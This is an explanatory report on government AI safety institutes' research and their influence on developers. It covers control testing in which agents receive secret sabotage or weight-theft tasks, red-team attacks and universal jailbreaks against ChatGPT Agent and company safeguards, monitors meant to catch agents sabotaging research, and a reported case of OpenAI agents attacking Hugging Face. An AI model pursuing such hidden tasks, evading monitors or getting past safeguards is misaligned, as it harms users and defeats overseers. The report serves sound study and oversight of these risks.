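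*Control* research is the study of how to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. The institute's free software, ControlArena, simulates the systems of an AI company. Researchers give an agent an ordinary programming job and a secret second task, such as stealing the model's weights or sabotaging safety research, and see whether the company's defences catch it.

*Alignment* research studies how to build systems that don't try to do harm. The institute started with honesty, because a dishonest system could hide every other problem. One method it studies is debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a judge rewards the more convincing one. This works only if lies are easier to expose than to defend. But a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would take impractically long to find the flaw. The agenda expresses optimism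 about solving this, though perhaps only under strict assumptions.

The team also looks for mathematical proofs that a system will be honest once its training has *converged*, or settled on a stable solution. Such a proof is useful only if someone can show that the training did converge, and it may not have if the model never tried the best strategy. The theory could have little to do with real models, so the agenda includes experiments to check it. These seem at least as important as the proofs.

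### How chatbots persuade

In December 2025 *Science* published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments the institute carried out with four universities. In the experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, before and after exchanging two to ten messages with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

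The main finding, that a model's training matters more than its size, also applied to its instructions. What the model knew about the person mattered least:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply of an open-weight model with a second model that predicts persuasiveness | 2.3 |
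| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is surprising, because many people fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

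The extra claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. UK AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model runs out of reliable facts and moves on to weaker claims. But being false doesn't seem to have made the claims persuasive, since telling another model to invent information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive.

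A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. But they were paid volunteers, and it is unclear how many people would choose to discuss policy with a chatbot for nine minutes, the average in the study. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future, and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions.

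A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, but they did not improve significantly.

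Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI might therefore have a smaller advantage in spoken conversation, since people talk much faster than they type.

The same researchers also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This partly answers the objection that people in experiments report changed opinions only to please the researchers, but these donors were still taking part in a study.

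### Society's resilience to AI

UK AISI's Societal Resilience team studies what happens when many people and organisations depend on AI. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, from July 2025, lists the team's four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical services such as energy grids, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team picks risks that could do serious harm and that it can realistically track and reduce.

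Nobody can build a test environment for a whole economy, so the team relies on surveys, interviews and data on how people use AI. In spring 2026, for example, the institute analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to find out what tasks agents were doing. The team also proposes measures for regulators and users as well as AI companies. This makes sense for a risk like a market crash, because several trading agents that each work as intended could together cause one, even if no developer made a mistake.

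The institute has published a lot about emotional dependence, but by the end of October 2026 its blog had no post devoted to financial markets. It may have shared its findings on markets privately with ministers.

### Grants to outside researchers

UK AISI's first grant programme, the Systemic Safety grants, had an initial £4 million, with £8.5 million earmarked overall, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. It received over 300 applications and in April 2025 announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists them. They ask practical questions about AI in use:

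- Can people stop AI from working out where they are from a photograph?
- How could false AI-generated content lead to disorder after a security incident?
- How should hospitals oversee language models?
- What do workers lose when a machine takes over part of their job?

A separate Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research closer to the institute's own, such as improving safeguards.

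The Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million, is much larger. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent on similar technical work the year before. The £15 million was still far less than the £59 million that ARIA, another British government funder, had put into a single AI safety programme.

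In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 projects and a total of £27 million. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries had competed for the money. The projects range widely:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives, and even deliberate forgetting, could shape an AI system's behaviour.
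- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose outcome is easier to predict.

OpenAI provides £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. These companies could steer the research towards problems that suit them. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, which reduces this risk, and projects on the theory of learning seem unlikely to make any particular company look good. The field is also small enough that the same people appear repeatedly. Bengio, for example, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board.

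Few results are available so far. The institute expected findings from the Systemic Safety projects within about a year, but by the end of October 2026 its blog had no summary of them. The Alignment Project's researchers have had less than ten months since the announcement, which is short for theoretical work. The institute had planned to open a second round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants should follow. An interruption in funding could be harmful in this field, because a researcher who leaves a university post for a one-off grant needs to know what comes next.

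### The American work on measurement and standards

The US center publishes much of its research as numbered documents in the NIST AI 800 series:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | How developers can manage the risk that people misuse their models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | How to run automated benchmark tests | Draft, comments until March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for evaluations | Published 2026 |
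| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published 2026 |

The draft on uplift has a number outside this series.

AI 800-3 separates a score on fixed questions from expected performance on similar ones. It also advises evaluators to state their statistical model, so that readers can see why two evaluators with the same scores report different levels of uncertainty.

The center held workshops with practitioners and reviewed research on monitoring to prepare AI 800-4, according to NIST. The document describes current monitoring practices and their problems. Testing before release can't show how a model will behave once customers connect it to their own data and tools, or the developer updates it. For example, a hospital may be the first to notice that an update has made a model worse at summarising patients' notes.

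The center also has an initiative on standards for AI agents. The center wants agents to work securely on a user's behalf and operate smoothly with other systems, so that people will trust and adopt them. For example, standards could give an online shop a reliable way to check that an agent represents the customer it names.

This research is less dramatic than the British work on control, but it could reach more people, because thousands of organisations that will never see an unreleased model still have to test and monitor the AI they buy. But the guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on how many of them follow it.

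Canada lets academics choose more of the subjects. Its institute joined the Alignment Project instead of building a rival fund, and funded four Canadian researchers through CIFAR. Two of them, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, belong to the Alberta institute Amii (Amii, 2026). India's institute also supports work on bias, which Britain's agenda leaves out.

### From "safety" to "security"

Critics of the British institute's new name say the institute dropped bias, discrimination and wider social harm in favour of national security. The government said in February 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the name reflected a "clearer, more focused remit". Peter Wallich, a senior research programme manager, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK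 government* that it reflected a focus on larger-scale risks.

The institute's publications support only part of the criticism:

| Subject | Before the new name | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Named in the founding paper, but in no blog post | Absent from the 2025 agenda and from blog posts |
| Persuasion and emotional influence | A study of whether people want human-like AI | Two large persuasion studies, surveys on emotional support |
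| Wider effects on society | Grants announced in 2024 | 20 projects funded, a new team, a study of productivity |

The critics are right that the institute gave up on bias and discrimination, although its work on them had been more an intention than an active programme. In 2024, UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* said that the institute had so far concentrated on how models themselves could be misused or cause accidental harm.

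They are mostly wrong about wider social harm, which gets more attention than before. The new team and the persuasion research are better evidence for this than the 20 grants, and the agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. The grants are weak evidence because the institute invited applications in October 2024, before the change.

Defenders argue that a small technical body should do a few things well. Few other organisations can test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent, while Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. This is a good reason to put weapons first, but a less convincing one to leave out discrimination altogether, because the institute studies financial stability even though Britain also has financial regulators. The institute's remit is also not very narrow, since it runs from cyberattacks to loneliness.

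The institute now leaves out harm to particular groups, such as a hiring system that wrongly rejects older applicants. An equality regulator can act on such a case but may lack the staff to find out why the model rejected them. The institute could share its testing methods with that regulator without setting up another research team, and the critics would have a stronger case if they asked for that instead of a return to the old name.

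## Effects on what AI developers do

After a government test, an AI company can fix a flaw that the testers found or change its mind about releasing the model. The company and its competitors can also start using the testers' tools and methods, and if enough companies do, the practice can become a technical standard and perhaps eventually a law. There is good evidence that companies fix flaws, but very little that a government test has ever changed a decision to release a model.

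### Flaws found and fixed

The most detailed evidence comes from posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In one, the US center found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and does other jobs for a user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites.

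At first the staff thought other protections in the product made the security flaws useless to attackers. They then found a way around those protections, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

In this case a government team clearly made a product safer, but the fix apparently came after the release. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the center's staff understand the system, but they attacked the released version.

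The other project was UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, fixing its policy enforcement, and retraining some of its classifiers, the programs that check conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI also tested its monitoring system against the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found. Retesting with old attacks is useful because a later software change can bring back a vulnerability that was already fixed.

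By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its experts could still find universal jailbreaks, but they had to use sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms in the process. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who did the same, but it had switched off bans for the testers.

Anthropic let both governments attack several early versions of its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It patched some of the weaknesses the testers found. It restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that attack would have left similar ones possible. The testers also questioned how much evidence Anthropic needed for its views on risk, and how it would monitor a model after release and respond to an emergency.

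| What the testers attacked | Testers | When they found flaws | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent's security | US center | Apparently after release | Fixed the flaws within one business day |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK AISI | May to August 2025, across two releases | Products, policy enforcement and classifiers |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Both | Before and after release | Patches, better detection and one redesign |

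Both governments endorsed these accounts but added little evidence of their own. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short note referring readers to the companies' posts. NIST did the same two weeks later and credited the US center's work with "concrete security improvements". CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the flaws were previously undiscovered, also relying on the companies' statements. The flaws were almost certainly real, since companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, but their claims about how well the repairs worked deserve more caution.

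Published totals for the flaws found are vague. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's 2025–26 annual report, write that UK AISI has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" in tests before release. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), an answer to a parliamentary question in March, refers only to "a large number". Even an exact count would be a poor measure of influence, since twelve reports might describe variants of one small weakness, while a single report led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards. The share of flaws that companies fixed, and how long they took, would be more useful.

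UK AISI found that some safeguards became much harder to break in this period. Government testing may have contributed, but so did the companies' own spending on safeguards, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### Could the companies have found the flaws themselves?

Other testers besides UK AISI also attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, including in three campaigns that took more than 5,000 hours. UK AISI still found more than a dozen problems, which suggests that OpenAI would have missed some of them without UK AISI. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of these problems its other testers had also found.

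The ChatGPT Agent case is probably the best evidence that outsiders add something to a company's own testing. The attack required people who understood both ordinary hacking and AI agents, and even they thought at first that the vulnerabilities were harmless. A company team preparing for a launch might have stopped there. OpenAI wrote that outside experts help it find problems it "might otherwise miss". But OpenAI could hire people with the same mix of skills, and they would have better access to its systems than any government.

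Some of the flaws might also never have caused harm. UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's internal monitors, and an attacker without that access would have had far more trouble finding some of them. The fixes were still worth making, particularly since attackers improve, but they may have prevented less harm than the number of reports suggests.

Companies could help show how much government testing adds by having their own team and a government team search for flaws separately, then publishing how far the two lists overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. In a hypothetical example, a company's team finds 20 flaws and a government team finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The company's team has found two-thirds of the flaws on the government's list. If it has also found two-thirds of all the flaws, there are 30 in total. The two teams together have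 found 25, so about five remain, compared with ten if only the company's team had searched.

The calculation is reliable only if every flaw is equally easy to find and the teams don't share hints. In practice both teams will find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate of hidden flaws too low. The estimate would still be much better evidence than a company's statement that the collaboration was valuable.

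### Release decisions

There seems to be no public case of a company delaying or cancelling a release because of a government test. The closest is probably the restriction on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, but the US government imposed it by order under its export powers, and Anthropic did not voluntarily change its plans in response to a test result.

The AI Security Institute says that its early access and close work with companies allow it to "support their safety-related decisions". This is a modest claim, because a company could receive that support and still release its model on schedule.

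OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is for outsiders to trace the effect of a test. UK AISI tested the model before its release in early September 2026, but published its findings on the model's simulated supply-chain attacks 25 days after launch and the Zero Energy results almost three months after launch.

These findings were published too late for outsiders to use in judging the release. Any effect they had would have been on later safeguards or the next model. The dates don't show that OpenAI ignored a warning, though. UK AISI described the supply-chain evaluation as new, so it may not have existed before the launch, and OpenAI may have seen results privately before they were published.

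That next model was GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had evidently already chosen the model's risk rating when UK AISI said that its Zero Energy results supported it. Such confirmation is useful because a company that underestimates a model may give it weaker safeguards, but it is a smaller effect than changing the rating would have been.

Developers report government tests in their *system cards*, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI, for example, refers readers to the ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 cards for more about the testing of its biological safeguards. But a system card is the developer's own account. It can record that a government tested a model and that the developer then changed something, without showing whether the developer had already planned the change. The British and American institutes published their own report on o1, which is better evidence of what the testers thought.

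The lack of a known delay is only limited evidence that government tests don't delay releases, because companies usually keep launch dates secret and could postpone one by a week unnoticed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been willing to describe embarrassing flaws in their safeguards, and delaying a launch for safety would make them look even more responsible. The US center alone has completed dozens of evaluations. If government tests often delayed releases, at least one example would probably have become public by now.

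### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

A company is more likely to act on a worrying result if it has decided in advance what counts as worrying. This was the idea behind the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do this. The companies agreed to consider outside evaluations, including those by governments, as appropriate.

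A company might set a threshold, such as a model being able to give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. A government test could then show that a model had reached the threshold when the company's own tests had missed it. In principle, a voluntary test could therefore directly affect a release.

Four more companies later joined the original 16 signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Eight of the 20 signatories had therefore not published the framework they promised. One was Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu. Its lack of a framework matters because its GLM models are open-weight.

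Even so, the commitments probably had some effect. The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled that year. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before the Seoul summit, so governments mostly spread an idea that the leading developers already had.

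In autumn 2024 UK AISI invited companies and researchers to a conference on designing and implementing frameworks, and in February 2025 it published papers on how safety cases could help companies implement theirs.

The main weakness of the companies' safety frameworks is that each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. Two companies could therefore make opposite decisions based on the same government test result, and both could claim to have kept their promise. A company can also rewrite its framework, though legislators have since made this harder in some places. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice has similar provisions for companies that sign it. The frameworks are therefore the clearest example of a voluntary safety practice becoming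 an obligation. Most of the credit belongs to the legislators and the companies that wrote the first frameworks, and a smaller part belongs to the testers.

### Tools and methods

UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, has spread widely, but mostly among other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it could become the standard tool for AI companies too, which suggests that it isn't yet.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published its *Engineering Playbook*, which explains how its testing platform works and links to the code where that is public. The playbook is for anyone from a single researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation that wants to build a whole platform. It should make testing cheaper for others, but another institute's use of the software does not by itself change anything at OpenAI or Google.

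Government testing may affect developers indirectly. If most testers use the same public software and tasks, a developer can run them and fix problems before a government tests the model. The developer can also train the model to do well on those tasks without making it any safer.

Safety cases are a better candidate for a method that has spread from these bodies to a developer. UK AISI announced in August 2024 that it was working on safety cases for AI. Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, the way staff run the training, and investigations when a model misbehaves. OpenAI says it is still working towards full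 safety cases.

The order of events is consistent with British influence, but OpenAI also had other reasons. It compares its plan with practice in aviation and nuclear power, and its own agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. The attack was probably a more urgent reason to write new rules for training than a two-year-old British research programme.

UK AISI may affect AI companies more directly by testing the monitors they use on their own agents. By July 2026 its control team was trying to defeat these monitors and had published early lessons. If a company relies on a monitor to catch an agent sabotaging its research, a weakness in that monitor can let sabotage go unnoticed long before the company releases anything.

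### From shared practice to standards

A practice usually becomes a standard slowly, and the testing bodies are still near the beginning of this process. Somebody writes down what seems to work, companies try it and object to the parts that don't, and a standards organisation agrees on a final text. Customers, insurers or regulators may then start to ask for it.

On 12 October 2026 UK AISI set out the practices and controls that it thought frontier developers needed most urgently. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the ways companies manage risk and oversee their models, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. Testing just before release would come too late to catch these risks. Three weeks earlier Burnham had committed Britain to working towards principles and standards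 for the secure development of the most capable systems.

The institute wants to develop the practices with companies and other technical bodies, not impose requirements, and hopes the practices could later inform formal standards. The proposals are less than two months old, so it is too early to expect much evidence that they have changed what companies do.

The same month, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more concrete guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It gives developers and testers ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. An organisation should first build technical controls and prepare its staff. It should watch for unexpected activity and check that its monitors work. When something goes wrong, it should preserve the evidence and shut the activity down, then strengthen containment before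 restarting. It should also coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

These steps are specific enough to apply to UK AISI's own incident in July. By that standard, the institute would have done badly on detection but much better on shutting the activity down, contacting affected people and publishing an account.

The three agencies count an incident as loss of control only if the agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The attack that the US center developed against ChatGPT Agent would not count, because an attacker would have been directing the agent. This definition separates loss of control from ordinary hacking, but a company may have to investigate for days before it knows which one occurred.

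The guidance is fairly likely to become routine because it builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many security teams already use. A company can add the new practices to its existing procedures instead of starting a separate programme for AI.

Other parts of AI safety may not be ready for standards. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports UK AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A standard based on such methods could reward companies for following steps that later fail. Incident response carries less of this risk, because keeping evidence and being able to stop an agent will be useful whichever safety methods turn out to work. Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027, which leaves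 little time to find out which other methods it should include.

### What happens when a company disagrees

*Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls UK AISI's work invaluable but says Britain relies too much on AI companies' cooperation. Companies don't have to give the institute a model before release, tell it about incidents, or act when its assessment differs from their own.

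If UK AISI concludes that a model's safeguards would not stop a capable terrorist and the developer disagrees, the developer can still release the model. The committee wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable. It identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. It recommends addressing them with a combination of laws, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

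Defenders of the present system mostly reply that cooperation gets results. Narayan told Parliament in March that close work with industry lets the two sides share information and reduce risks. OpenAI makes the related argument that a continuing project can go deeper than a single test before a launch. This is partly convincing, because a law could require a company to hand over a model but could hardly make its engineers meet the testers every week and rebuild a prototype between meetings.

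But this does not address the committee's point about disagreement. The September 2025 accounts describe flaws that the companies wanted to fix, and fixing a classifier costs much less than postponing a major product. The accounts can't show what a company would do if the testers asked for something expensive. UK AISI says it is not a regulator and doesn't want to mandate requirements. That position is consistent, but it leaves the problem to ministers.

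*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the British think tank GovAI, argues that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while much of the risk depends on how developers use and control models inside the company. GovAI wants independent evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, including to internal systems, staff and documents. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. The heads of several frontier companies have recently committed to hosting such evaluators.

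Evaluators who are still at a company three months after testing a model could more easily see whether it acted on their findings. Those who visit for only a week may never learn what happened to their report. Evaluators who stay would still need protection if they criticised the company, so the terms of their work and their right to publish matter as much as their access.

### Should UK AISI depend less on early access?

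Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that UK AISI should rely less on seeing models before release, because the White House had just shown how easily that access could disappear. They wanted the institute to do more for Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and check AI systems for customers. It could maintain Inspect as shared infrastructure and help decide what tests an AI system must pass before, say, an electricity network uses it. Britain's national accreditation service would certify the testing firms. They also wanted more research on neglected subjects, such as how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done.

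They accept that the industry work would need a wider mandate and could overstretch the technical staff. They give becoming a research funder as an example of what to avoid, although UK AISI already funds outside research.

Their plan could give the institute influence that does not depend on developers' goodwill, because developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate if British hospitals and power companies bought only systems that a certified firm had tested. American officials could not stop a London firm from using Inspect. But Britain is a small part of the world market, and a developer might find it cheaper to give up some British public contracts than to redesign a model.

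The plan would also put less effort into the work best supported by evidence. UK AISI helped OpenAI strengthen its biological safeguards because it could attack prototypes and read the monitors' reasoning, which an assurance firm with an ordinary customer account could not do. Some useful tests do not require early access. The US center found ChatGPT Agent's flaws in the released product, and OpenAI fixed them in a day. Testing after release works when the developer runs the product on its own servers and can update it for everyone at once, but it would find such flaws too late in an open-weight model.
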